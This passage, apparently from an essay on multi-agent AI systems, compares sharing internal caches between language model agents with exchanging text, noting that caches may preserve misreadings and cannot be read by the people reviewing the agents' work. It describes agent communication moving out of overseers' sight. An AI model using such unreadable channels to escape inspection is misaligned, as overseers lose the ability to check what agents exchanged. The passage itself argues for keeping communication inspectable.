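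Caches also may not fix an interpretation mismatch. The first stage of Chen and colleagues' training teaches the adapter to give the receiver the same internal state that reading the text would produce. If the coder would take "client" to mean the customers' app, an adapter that did this perfectly would preserve that reading, even if the planner meant the payment library. The second stage could correct some readings, but the tests used questions with known answers, not instructions that the two models understood differently. Caches seem more promising against relay drift than against mismatches, because no model has to shorten or reword the source.

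The other drawback is that people can't read them. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* acknowledges that text is easier to inspect and debug, and suggests keeping text for people while agents use another channel. Someone would then have to verify that the text matches what the agents exchanged. If the shop's tester sends "Payment tests passed", a person reviewing the failed release can see that the failure count is missing. With a cache from the smallest Qwen3 model in these experiments, the reviewer would instead see 576 lists of numbers for every token.
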